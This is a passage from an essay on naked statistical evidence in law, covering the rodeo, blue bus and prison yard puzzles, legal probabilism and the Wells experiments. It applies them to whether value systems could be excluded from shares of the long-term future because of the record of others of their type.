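# Naked Statistical Evidence and the Exclusion of Value Systems by Type

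## The rodeo and bus puzzles, and what it means to exclude a value system

Naked statistical evidence is evidence only of how common something is in a group to which the accused belongs. Courts rarely hold anyone liable on such evidence alone, even when the odds are high, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over whether that reluctance makes sense. A similar question arises about value systems, which are sets of ultimate aims and moral beliefs that people, institutions or other agents could act on. Whoever decides how humanity uses its resources over the very long run will also have to decide which value systems get a part in it, and whether it is acceptable to exclude one because most systems like it have caused suffering.

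Type-based exclusion means excluding a value system only because of the record of other value systems of the same type. It appears similar to charging a spectator for admission because most of the crowd sneaked in. How similar it is depends on the details of a few legal puzzles and on what a share of the future would be.

### Three cases and their eyewitness twins

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out the best-known case in 1977, in a passage that Schauer (2021) quotes in full in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and both sides in the lawsuit agree that only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The chance that A didn't pay is therefore 501 in 1,000, or 50.1 percent. A civil claimant has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so it seems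 the organisers should recover the admission money from A. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust, and most later writers have agreed. The same argument also works against each of the other 999 spectators, so organisers who sued everybody would collect 1,000 admissions for 501 unpaid seats, and the 499 people who had already paid would pay twice.

Comparing the head count with a witness's testimony is awkward at Cohen's own figure, because a witness who is right 50.1 percent of the time is hardly better than a coin toss. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, uses a version in which only 300 of the 1,000 paid, which puts the chance of cheating at 70 percent. Suppose a steward says she saw this particular man go over the fence, and 70 percent of her identifications are correct. A court could find against him on her word. It very likely would not do so on the head count alone, though the chance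 of a mistake is 30 percent either way.

The blue bus case comes from Tribe's law review article *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). A blue bus negligently runs someone down. The victim cannot say whose bus it was, but can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) compares a statistical version of the case with an eyewitness version, using the same probability in both. In the first, the Blue Bus Company owns about 70 percent of the buses in the area, and nobody knows anything more. In the second, an eyewitness identifies the bus as one of the company's, and such identifications by her are correct about 70 percent of the time. Courts are willing to base a finding on her testimony. They typically will not base one on the market share, and in most jurisdictions it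 is unclear whether they would even admit the figure.

In the criminal version, 100 prisoners are exercising in a prison yard when 99 of them carry out a planned attack on a guard. The hundredth knew nothing of the plan and could not have stopped it. No evidence shows who joined in, and a prosecutor charges one prisoner picked at random, who is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Ross points out that courts sometimes convict on the testimony of one direct eyewitness when nothing points the other way, even though many eyewitness accounts of stressful events are less than 99 percent reliable. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, discusses an earlier version with a 4 percent risk of error and wonders whether statistical evidence differs only in making that risk explicit. He doubts that this could support a strong moral distinction, but finds the intuition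 too stubborn to dismiss.

Lawyers call the eyewitness's report individualized evidence, meaning evidence tied to the particular case. Enoch and colleagues warn against mistaking this label for a solution, because a market share also indicates something about the particular bus, and the report's extra tie to the case still needs an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what that tie is. One proposal is that the witness would probably have reported something else if the bus had been someone else's.

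### The real bus

Tribe based the bus puzzle on a real case with rather different facts. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour. It forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had buses leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:10, 12:45, 1:15 and 2:15 for a thirty-minute run that included Main Street. The 12:45 should therefore have been on the road at the time, travelling in the opposite direction to Smith.

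The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never considered the case, and the state's Supreme Judicial Court upheld that ruling in January 1945. Justice Spalding, in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), reasoned that the franchise did not keep private or chartered buses off the street, so the ownership of the bus was a matter of conjecture. Perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favored Smith, but that was not enough. A tribunal had to actually believe the claim on the evidence, even if some doubts remained. Spalding borrowed two illustrations from an earlier Massachusetts decision. A court may not find that an undescribed new car is colored merely because colored cars outnumber black ones among this year's models. Nor may it find that a particular man died of something other than cancer merely because only a minority of men die of cancer.

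Teachers have since tidied the case up a good deal. Nobody in *Smith* put a percentage before the court, as Tribe says in a footnote, and the opinion contains no blue bus. The classroom plaintiff has a fleet share and nothing else, whereas Smith had a street, a franchise and a timetable. Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) gives a typical classroom version, which stipulates negligence and injury and also stipulates that no buses run in the area except those of two named companies. That last change seems the most important, because a stray chartered bus was exactly the possibility on which the court relied. (Schauer adds that nobody claimed the chance of such a bus came anywhere near 50 percent, so "somewhat" was probably an understatement.)

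*Smith* therefore supports the classroom lesson less clearly than its fame suggests. The judges did hold that favorable odds are not enough, but the case had no figures and some evidence about the time and place. Tribe thinks the decision makes sense as a demand for individualized proof of identity from any plaintiff who cannot explain why she has none. He thinks it makes no sense as a demand for a few extra points of probability, at least if courts want to make as few mistakes as possible.

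### What the standards of proof require

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act against someone. The civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence in America and the balance of probabilities in Britain. The criminal standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Legal probabilism is the view that proving a claim to either standard just means showing that its probability meets a threshold. On this view, the probability of a civil claim must be above 0.5. The criminal threshold has no official value, but Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, suggests around 0.9.

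Such numbers could come from comparing the expected harm of each verdict. Let a wrongful conviction be *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let *p* be the probability of guilt. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) for convicting and *p* for acquitting, so convicting does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). In a dispute over money, the two mistakes seem about equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is one half. John Adams said in a 1770 trial speech, quoted in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, that he would rather five guilty people go free than one innocent person suffer. If one reads that ratio as a value for *k*, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent. William Blackstone's more famous ratio of ten to one gives 10/11, or about 91 percent.

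On this view the puzzles have easy answers that most people cannot accept. A loses at a probability of 0.501, and the Blue Bus Company loses at 0.7 or 0.8. The random prisoner goes to jail at 0.99, well above Blackstone's threshold, and anyone who finds 0.99 too low can imagine a yard with 999 attackers among 1,000 prisoners. The civil cases are a bigger problem for probabilism than the criminal one. Someone might sincerely have a reasonable doubt about the prisoner, but it is very hard to deny that 70 percent is more likely than not, which is all the civil standard seems to require.

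Legal anti-probabilists conclude that nobody can prove a claim in court just by showing that its probability exceeds some threshold. Spalding's actual-belief test appears to be a similar judicial view. But the puzzles do not require this conclusion. As Ross notes, a legal system could keep its thresholds and separately rule that naked statistics are inadmissible, or legally insufficient, before anyone weighs the evidence. Or it could accept the statistics and hold that people's intuitions are mistaken.

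If proof is only a matter of probability, excluding a value system by its type requires only an accurate frequency and a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be. If proof requires more than probability, even a very bad record among similar systems might never be enough by itself to exclude one.

### What a share of the future is

Nobody has divided up the long-term future yet, so we need to define what a share of it would be. Most literally, it would be a share of resources, such as land, energy and perhaps eventually star systems. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-run future might go well, gives an example on the largest scale. Most people in the example hold ordinary moral views and want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible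 sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted, by its own standards, even if one group were much smaller than the other.

An arrangement like that is a form of moral trade, an exchange that parties with different values each regard as an improvement by their own values. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives a more everyday example. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change for its own sake. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small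 inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Either can end the deal at any time.

Ord measures the gains from a trade against what each party would do without it. If a value system is excluded from resources, its adherents have nothing to offer, so they lose both their share and the trades they could have made with it, and everyone else loses a trading partner. But everyone else might be better off without that partner, so wanting to keep some value systems away from resources is not simply intolerance. Ord concedes that a trade is only guaranteed to be better by the values of the people who make it, and may be worse by the values of outsiders. Forethought also worries that someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extract concessions from someone who cares. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, a small fraction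 of resources spent on carrying out such threats could wipe out most of the value of the future.

Giving a value system a share can also mean giving it a say in the long reflection, a proposed period of collective moral deliberation before anyone takes irreversible decisions about the future. Proponents argue that people today have done very little moral thinking compared with what they could do, and that later generations might be unable to undo early decisions. The deliberation need not end in agreement. Forethought compares people's present views to walkers who set out from one spot and have gone ten metres. Their closeness now is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. If so, a long reflection could leave people with more to divide and trade over than they had at the start. A place in it would still matter because the participants would help to set the terms, and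 some writers would bar fanatics because of the historical record.

Exclusion means denying a value system any share of either kind. Restricting what its adherents may do is different. Suppose a doctrine teaches that suffering ennobles people. A rule against creating beings who suffer would bind the doctrine's followers along with everyone else, but they could still keep their resources, vote and trade. One can argue for such a rule without statistics about doctrines. The distinction is not always clear, though. Forethought points out that a majority could ban activities that it does not care about but a minority prizes. A ban targeted closely enough at the one thing a minority wants would effectively exclude that minority's value system.

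People are punished for what they have done. A follower of the doctrine who has never hurt anyone has done nothing to deserve punishment, and excluding the doctrine need not punish her. Her welfare would still count in everyone's calculations. She could keep her home and her civil rights, and she could change her mind about the doctrine at any time. But she could not direct any part of the long-term future toward the doctrine's aims.

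### The analogy, part by part

Cohen and Tribe were writing about courts, so this report has to draw the comparison with value systems itself. Enoch and colleagues lend it some support when they remark that the problem also arises in public policy and in judgments about the future, such as how dangerous someone is.

| In court | For a value system |
|---|---|
| The defendant: spectator A, the bus company, the random prisoner | The value system whose share is in question |
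| The group: the crowd, the town's buses, the yard | Other value systems of the same type |
| The frequency: 501 in 1,000, 70 percent, 99 in 100 | The proportion of those systems whose adherents caused grave suffering |
| The alleged act: slipping in unpaid, hitting the victim, attacking the guard | Causing grave suffering, if its adherents get a share |
| Individualized evidence: an eyewitness | Something about this system in particular, such as its own adherents' conduct |
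| The verdict: liable or guilty | Exclusion |
| The errors: a wrong verdict for or against | Wrongful exclusion of a harmless system, wrongful inclusion of a harmful one |

Some rows fit better than others. A crowd at a rodeo has a definite membership, but whoever sorts value systems decides what belongs to a "type". The row for the alleged act fits even less well. In the bus case, everyone starts from a known harm and looks for who caused it. With value systems, people start from a candidate and ask whether it is one of the bad ones, as in the rodeo and prison yard cases.

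Schauer thinks those two cases are badly constructed for this reason. Courts try people for specific acts. The organisers would have to accuse A of one particular fraudulent entry out of 501, and the chance that A made that entry is 1 in 1,000. Likewise, if the guard died of a single knife wound, the chance that the random prisoner inflicted it is 1 in 100. On this view, the refusal to hold A liable tells us little about statistics, because the claim would fail on the odds alone. The objection does not apply to the bus case, where the wrong is specific and people are still reluctant to impose liability.

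A charge that a value system "would cause grave suffering" is at least as unspecific as the one against A. How much that matters depends on whether the rule against vague charges is a good one, which Schauer doubts. He imagines a man whom four women credibly accuse of sexual assault, with an 80 percent chance of guilt on each charge and the charges independent of one another. If conviction requires a probability of guilt above 90 percent, he would be acquitted on all four charges. Yet the chance that he committed at least one assault is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84 percent. If it is wrong to acquit him, a body dividing up the future may not need to say exactly what harm it fears either.

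The verdict row leaves out a difference in what the decision-makers can do. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* describes the statistician's easy solution to the civil puzzles, which is to scale the award to the odds. If rodeo admission costs a dollar, each spectator pays about fifty cents; if the Blue Bus Company is 80 percent likely to be responsible for $1,000 of damage, it pays $800. Courts almost never do this, but resources can be divided in any proportion, so people who distrust a value system could give it a smaller share instead of none. Whether this helps depends on how the potential harm grows with the share. If a doctrine's adherents could do something terrible with one planet, cutting their share from a galaxy to a planet would not make anyone much safer.

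The analogy could also fail because exclusion concerns harm that has not happened. A either paid or did not, and the court is trying to find out which. A value system's adherents have not yet received their share, so nobody can find out what they did with it. People already use class records to make decisions about the future, and few find this paradoxical. Insurers charge teenage male drivers more, and some towns regulate pit bulls even though, as Schauer's chapter grants, most pit bulls are probably not dangerous. If exclusion is closer to a breed ban than to a verdict, the courts' reluctance may have little bearing on it. But a dog's owner can cite its record of good behavior, while adherents of a completely excluded value system may never get the chance to act in a way that would show the exclusion was a mistake.

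The other difference is in how the type is defined. Sitting at a rodeo does not incline anybody to climb fences, and a company's large fleet does not make its drivers careless. But people can sort value systems by what they teach, and those teachings plausibly affect what followers will do. If a doctrine belongs to a type because it teaches that outsiders deserve to suffer, its membership is already some evidence about that doctrine in particular, and the statistic is not quite naked. If the type is as broad as "religions" or "revolutionary movements", membership is about as informative as a seat at the rodeo.

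## The case that a bad enough class record is enough

A legal probabilist would accept a type's record as sufficient reason to exclude a value system, provided that the record was accurate and bad enough, even if the type were as uninformative as a seat at the rodeo. On this view a court should find against the Blue Bus Company, and whoever divides up the long-term future should exclude a value system once enough others of its type have caused grave suffering. Few people defend even the legal part of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), probabilism is a minority view among legal scholars, and most writers on naked statistics try to justify the common reluctance to rely on them rather than argue against it. The arguments against this reluctance are still fairly strong, and some of them get stronger when there could be very many victims.

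### Every witness belongs to a class

A court that believes an eyewitness's report about one particular bus also relies on a generalization, namely that people who report such things under such conditions are usually right. The steward's 70 percent is a frequency in a class of past identifications. People can disagree about which class the eyewitness belongs to, since she might both give a detailed description and be nervous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Schauer among several writers who contest the line between individualized and statistical evidence for reasons like this. Even recognizing a face puts the defendant in the class of people with those features. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1987 that all evidence is probabilistic and statistical evidence "merely explicitly so", a remark that Krauss cites in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*.

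A fingerprint examiner usually tells the court in plain words that two prints match, though some critics would prefer her to give the odds of a chance match, as DNA analysts do. Ross (2020) points out in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* that a ban on bare statistics could then have the strange result that the same print is enough to convict a defendant if the examiner describes the match in words, but not if she gives the number.

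The probabilist next argues that convicting on a high enough base rate leads to fewer mistakes. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, use a version of the prison yard with 25 prisoners, 24 of whom killed the guard. Convicting all 25 would produce one wrong verdict, while acquitting them all would produce 24. To the objection that a court decides the case in front of it and not a long run of cases, Koehler and Shaviro reply that a long run is made up of individual cases, and that every prisoner has the same 96 percent chance of guilt until something distinguishes him from the rest. Even then, the base rate, meaning the frequency before anyone considers the particular case, still matters. An unusually peaceful prisoner is less likely than the others to have joined in, but he is still far more likely to be guilty than he would be in a yard with one killer.

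People who ignore base rates also misjudge eyewitness testimony. In a problem that Koehler and Shaviro take from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies either color correctly 80 percent of the time. In 100 such accidents, he would report 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs as Blue. So the chance that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 41 percent. Most people give a much higher figure because they ignore the mix of cabs, which amounts to assuming, without any reason, that half the cabs are Blue.

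The same arithmetic applies to value systems. Suppose 85 percent of the systems of some type have caused grave suffering, and an inspector who judges systems correctly 80 percent of the time reports that a new one is harmless. The chance that it is harmless is only 41 percent. Someone who ignores the type out of fairness and relies on the inspector alone would put the chance at 80 percent, and might admit a system that is more likely dangerous than harmless.

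Koehler and Shaviro argue that refusing good statistics leads to more wrong verdicts, and that people who think this is justified should admit they are accepting those errors. They do not conclude that courts should use more statistics, because courts have other aims besides accuracy, which is why they respect confidential communications and refuse to let anyone torture witnesses. Krauss goes further and argues that statistics alone should be enough for a verdict. Philosophers may be right that a market share cannot give a jury knowledge, but Krauss asks why a jury needs knowledge if it can reach an accurate verdict without it. Inaccurate verdicts harm the victims of crimes and torts, including future victims.

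David Kaye, a legal scholar sympathetic to probabilism, has suggested a less drastic answer for some of the puzzles. If a plaintiff offers only a market share, the lack of other evidence is itself suspicious, and the court should lower its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. This could explain, without giving up the threshold, why the Blue Bus Company should win. It works less well for the prison yard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because there the missing evidence is nobody's fault. Both situations could arise with value systems. If a doctrine's adherents have governed a province for a century, and a rival who wants them excluded talks only about other doctrines of the same type, the rival has probably looked at the province and found little to complain about. We can't infer this if the adherents have never governed anything, because the rival would have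 no record to criticize.

### How high the probability has to be

The comparison of expected harms that gave a threshold for convictions also gives one for exclusion. Let *p* be the probability that a value system would cause grave suffering if its adherents got a share, and let *C* be the cost of each mistake. The rule is then: exclude when

*p* > *C*(wrongful exclusion) / [*C*(wrongful exclusion) + *C*(wrongful inclusion)].

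The legal calculation counts only the harm from mistaken decisions, though some legal scholars would also count the benefits of correct ones. For value systems, we can address this by counting all the good that a wrongly excluded system would have done as part of the harm of excluding it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table applies three ratios to two imaginary types, using each type's frequency as *p*.

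| Which mistake is worse | Threshold | Type in which 1 in 5 caused grave suffering | Type in which 1 in 50 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusion, 10 times | 10/11, about 0.91 | Admit | Admit |
| Wrongful inclusion, 9 times | 1/10, or 0.10 | Exclude | Admit |
| Wrongful inclusion, 99 times | 1/100, or 0.01 | Exclude | Exclude |

The first row gives a harmless value system the same protection Blackstone gave an innocent defendant. Anyone who adopts this standard could exclude hardly any type on its record alone, because few human groupings have behaved badly more than nine times in ten. The second row roughly reverses the criminal standard, so a 10 percent chance of guilt is enough. Many people would find that monstrous in a courtroom. It seems less monstrous if wrongly excluding people deprives them of a say over distant galaxies, while wrongly including them lets them fill those galaxies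 with suffering.

The rule becomes impractical in the third row, where the threshold of 0.01 requires a value system to be at least 99 percent safe. The evidence could hardly ever show this. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance about a frequency, puts the chance that the next case will be bad at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without a bad one. A type would therefore need 98 harmless examples and no harmful ones to bring the figure down to 0.01. It seems unlikely that many types have had 98 separate trials in power, let alone 98 harmless ones. If wrongful inclusion were a million times worse than wrongful exclusion, the threshold would be about one in a million. Nobody could meet it, so the people applying the rule would have to exclude themselves too.

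Applying the rule to one system at a time also hides the total loss. Suppose ten value systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing grave suffering. A threshold of 0.01 excludes all ten, but the chance that every one of them was harmless is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Each exclusion also leaves fewer parties to trade with and fewer participants in the long reflection, so the tenth exclusion probably loses more than the first, while the formula treats the loss as fixed.

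A defender of the rule can reply that enormous stakes should make both mistakes worse. If the share is a galaxy, wrongly excluding a harmless system loses a galaxy's worth of whatever good its adherents would have done. Doubling the size of the share doubles both losses and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio becomes extreme only if there is a further asymmetry, for example if suffering matters far more than happiness, or if adherents could use their share to threaten everybody else. The low threshold would then come from a moral view or a strategic fear and depend very little on the class record, so two people who agreed about every historical frequency could still set their thresholds at 0.91 and 0.01.

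### What victims lose when statistics do not count

Most discussions of naked statistics focus on the defendant, but Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, asks what happens to the injured party. If statistics can never be enough, every pedestrian who has only statistics will lose, however badly the bus hurt her, and these losses add up across cases. Ross calls a case an epistemic gap when somebody has clearly wronged the victim and the culprit belongs to a known group, but the victim has no ordinary evidence of which member it was.

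The best-known American example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. In the middle of the twentieth century, several companies sold DES, a synthetic estrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. About thirty years later, it emerged that the drug had caused cancers in some of the women's daughters and that the companies had been negligent in testing and advertising it. By then a daughter could rarely find out whose pills her mother had taken. Under ordinary rules all the daughters would have lost, because none could prove that a particular company had caused her cancer. The court instead developed market-share liability, which made each company pay in proportion to its share of the market, although this was certain to make some companies pay for cancers they had not caused.

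British judges reached a similar result for asbestos. Workers in heavy industry often had several employers who negligently exposed them to the dust. A medical theory popular at the time held that a single fiber could cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, but nobody could tell which employer was responsible for that fiber. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed a worker to recover damages from an employer who had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought the injustice "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

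Ross thinks courts should extend this reasoning to the blue bus case. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 65 percent of the buses, the Red Bus Company runs 35 percent, and the victim's losses are *n*. If the court dismisses the case, an injustice of size *n* remains. If each company pays by market share, either Red wrongly pays 0.35*n* or Blue wrongly pays 0.65*n*, and both are less than *n*. Ross also describes a Monopoly Bus Company that runs the only regular service on a road where one bus in 10,000 is privately owned. Denying that victim any compensation seems perverse, and Ross thinks the ordinary blue bus case differs from this one only in degree.

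Ross admits that the bus case differs from *Sindell* in one awkward way. All the drug companies had been negligent, so the court risked making a company pay for a cancer it hadn't caused, but never made an innocent company pay. Only one bus company was negligent, so the same approach could hold an innocent one liable. Ross replies that if the companies' safety standards are about equally good, market share roughly measures the risk that each imposes on pedestrians. He adds that bus companies could cheaply fit trackers to their vehicles, so they are partly to blame if nobody knows where the buses were.

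Admitting a value system could harm anyone who would live under its adherents' control, including any beings those adherents might create. Ross's main point applies fairly directly to these potential victims. A rule that class records can never justify exclusion would admit every dangerous system that nobody has individualized evidence against, and the victims would bear the harm. They might be worse off than the DES daughters, who could at least sue. A court cannot compensate people who are dead or beyond its reach, so protection would have to come before the harm.

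The rest of the argument fits less well. An epistemic gap starts with a proven wrong, but here nobody has yet done anything. There are no losses to compensate, and the adherents of a new doctrine need not have been negligent. Ross also argues that multinational corporations can bear a mistake more easily than dying laborers can. Whether that supports exclusion depends on who wants it. If a powerful majority wants to exclude a small sect, the sect is less able to bear the mistake. The point about trackers doesn't apply to adherents who have never had power over anyone. It does apply to those who already have people in their power and won't let outsiders see how they treat them, because they are responsible for the lack of evidence.

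### Several statistics pointing the same way

The usual puzzles have only one statistic. Ross adds more to see whether people's reluctance survives. The Blue Company runs 75 percent of the buses and the Red Company 25 percent. Fresh tire marks at the scene could only have come from a brand that is on 90 percent of Blue's buses and 5 percent of Red's. Then the police find a type of hubcap that is on 96 percent of Blue's buses and 2 percent of Red's. Ross doesn't calculate the combined odds, but this is easy with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The fleet shares give odds of 3 to 1 that the bus was Blue's. The tire marks have a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, which raises the odds to 54 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. The hubcap's ratio is 96/2, or 48, which raises the odds to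 2,592 to 1.

It is hard to believe that the victim should lose at this point. Yet all the evidence still consists of frequencies in classes of buses, so Ross concludes that people cannot be objecting to the original case because its evidence is statistical. An opponent could answer that the tire marks and the hubcap differ from a market share because the bus that did the damage left them behind. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, the police would probably have found something else. On this reading, Ross has added some individualized evidence that is stated as frequencies.

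We can construct a similar case for a value system. If three-quarters of the systems with some broad trait have caused grave suffering, and a certain doctrine appears in 90 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, then a candidate with both the trait and the doctrine has a 98 percent chance of being harmful. The opponent can't give quite the same reply here, because the candidate's harm has not happened yet and so has left no traces like the tire mark. But the doctrine might be a cause of the harm, which would also connect it to the particular case.

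The multiplication is only safe if the pieces of evidence are independent. British courts learned this from the case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons died in 1996 and 1998. A pediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in such a family was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two deaths. This ignored genetic or environmental causes that the brothers might have shared. The jury convicted Clark of murder, but judges reversed the conviction on appeal. Ross assumes no known correlation between the tires and the hubcaps. If they were as closely correlated as his figures allow, 90 percent of Blue's buses and 2 percent of Red's would have both, and the odds would be 135 to 1. Those odds are still very high, but the chance of a mistake is about 19 times greater than if the tires and hubcaps were independent.

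Traits of value systems are probably much more correlated than bus parts are. A movement that claims to have the final truth is also more likely to punish dissent and to regard outsiders as enemies. Someone who multiplies the figures for three such traits may be counting one fact three times. Combined class records could still be strong evidence, but the calculation needs data on how often the traits occur together, and there are few historical cases.

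### What courts do with poisons

Courts already accept statistics as proof of causation in toxic torts, which are lawsuits over harm from substances such as asbestos, insecticides or lead paint. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, explains that the plaintiff has to prove both general causation (that the substance can cause this kind of illness) and specific causation (that it caused this plaintiff's illness). To prove general causation, plaintiffs often use studies showing that exposure more than doubles the risk.

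The Supreme Court of Texas gave a worked example in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). Suppose 6 in 1,000 people get a disease without taking a drug. If 9 in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, only 3 of the 9 cases are extra, so the drug probably did not cause any given case. If more than 12 in 1,000 do, more than half the cases are extra, and the drug more likely than not caused a given patient's illness. The court recognized that this link between epidemiology and the standard of proof was controversial and might be too simple.

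To establish specific causation, a doctor testifies and rules out the other plausible causes one by one. Sridharan thinks that this too is purely statistical, because the doctor has not observed the chemical causing the illness. She has only shown that the alternatives are less likely, and she would give the same testimony if one of the very rare causes had been responsible. The main philosophical explanations of what is wrong with market shares would therefore apply to her testimony as well, though courts regularly act on it. Courts did not invent this practice to help victims of pollution, since Massachusetts courts were accepting doctors' testimony about a "probable cause" by 1929, well before *Smith v. Rapid Transit*.

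Sridharan does not conclude that the bus company should pay. The doctor answers the question before the court, and the defense can check her methods and cross-examine her. A juror who starts from a market share has to take several further steps alone, such as assuming that the company's drivers are no more careful than anyone else's, and the defendant never gets a chance to challenge them. Sridharan also objects to courts that would infer specific causation from a doubled risk alone.

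A probabilist can accept much of this. In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) argues that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that working out the probability takes causal reasoning as well as statistics. If so, a raw frequency among value systems of a type is only a first estimate of *p*, and someone has to explain openly how the type leads to harm and why this candidate would be no exception. It is unclear whether any expert could do this. Sridharan suggests that there may be no experts on, for example, whether Kantians are less likely than utilitarians to commit fraud. Predicting what followers of either theory would do with a galaxy is much harder.

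*Havner* also suggests a repair to the threshold formula. The Texas judges compared people who took the drug with people who did not, because some would have fallen ill anyway. Likewise, if 9 in 10 regimes of some type caused grave suffering, that sounds damning until one learns that 6 in 10 regimes of every type did. A share taken from one value system would normally go to another, and the new holder might also do harm. Let *b* be the probability that it would. Excluding the first system then prevents harm only to the extent that *p* is greater than *b*, and the rule becomes: exclude when

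*p* > [*C*(wrongful exclusion) + *b* × *C*(wrongful inclusion)] / [*C*(wrongful exclusion) + *C*(wrongful inclusion)].

If wrongful inclusion is 99 times worse and *b* is 5 percent, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, so the ten systems with a 5 percent chance of harm would all stay in. The rule no longer absurdly excludes everybody, but it is still severe. As the stakes increase, the threshold falls toward *b*, and in the limit any system riskier than its replacement is excluded. If the alternative is to leave the galaxy empty, *b* is zero and the original problem returns.

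### The Wells experiments

If so many arguments favor following the odds, people's reluctance to do so might be a bias. The psychologist Gary Wells published the first experiments on this reluctance in 1992, and *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes them. Mock jurors read about Mrs. Prob, who is color-blind and was walking her dog along a county road when a bus swerved and killed the dog. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. Some jurors learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80 percent of the buses and 80 percent of the traffic. Others learned that a weigh-station attendant, ten minutes' drive away, had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident, and that his entries were correct 80 percent of the time.

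Jurors in both groups gave about the same probability that a Blue bus was responsible, well above one half. But only a small minority of those with the traffic figures found the company liable, while those with the attendant's log did so far more often. Psychologists call this the Wells effect. Wells thought that evidence persuades jurors when they would have to disbelieve it if the defendant were innocent. If a Grey bus killed the dog, the log entry must be wrong, but the traffic figures could still be correct.

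Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect, but their results went against Wells's explanation. Jurors also do not seem to simply prefer trusting a human being, since they accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a witness's. The best-supported explanation was that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent, though Tripp reports that direct measures of imagination accounted for only part of the effect.

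In a common form of the statistical evidence, which Tripp used, an investigator compares the tire tracks on the dog with every bus and finds that they match 8 of Blue's 10 buses and 2 of Grey's 10. This should trouble people on both sides, because the bus that hit the dog left those tracks, just as in Ross's example, yet earlier mock jurors were still reluctant to find Blue liable. So a physical trace is apparently not enough to overcome the reluctance at 80 percent. The probability may matter more. Ross cites a 1996 study by Edward Wright and colleagues in which the effect largely disappeared at 99.9 percent.

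Tripp calls the jurors' behavior a grave error in judgment, because the law requires only a probability above 50 percent. But it is an error only if the legal standard is a probability, which is disputed. The experiments show that something besides the stated probability affects verdicts, but they cannot show whether it should. The jurors also may not have believed the probabilities they wrote down, since, as Tripp notes, they could easily copy the figure from the case summary. A juror who writes "80 percent" but privately suspects that Mrs. Prob's lawyer is holding something back may be reasoning much as Kaye recommends.

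The result at 99.9 percent suggests that people require a much higher probability from statistics than from a witness, rather than rejecting statistics on principle. If they felt the same way about value systems, they might rarely accept excluding them by type unless the type had almost no harmless members. No experiment described here tested that, and losing any part in the long-term future is much more serious than losing a lawsuit over a dog.

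## The case that class statistics are the wrong kind of evidence

Most philosophers who write about naked statistics think the mock jurors were right. They hold that a market share is the wrong kind of evidence for a verdict, so a larger share would not help much. Gardiner's *Legal Evidence and Knowledge* quotes a 1902 ruling in which the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine required the plaintiff to offer "evidence other than a majority of chances". Philosophers have proposed at least five explanations of what this other evidence has that a majority of chances lacks, and all of them face serious objections.

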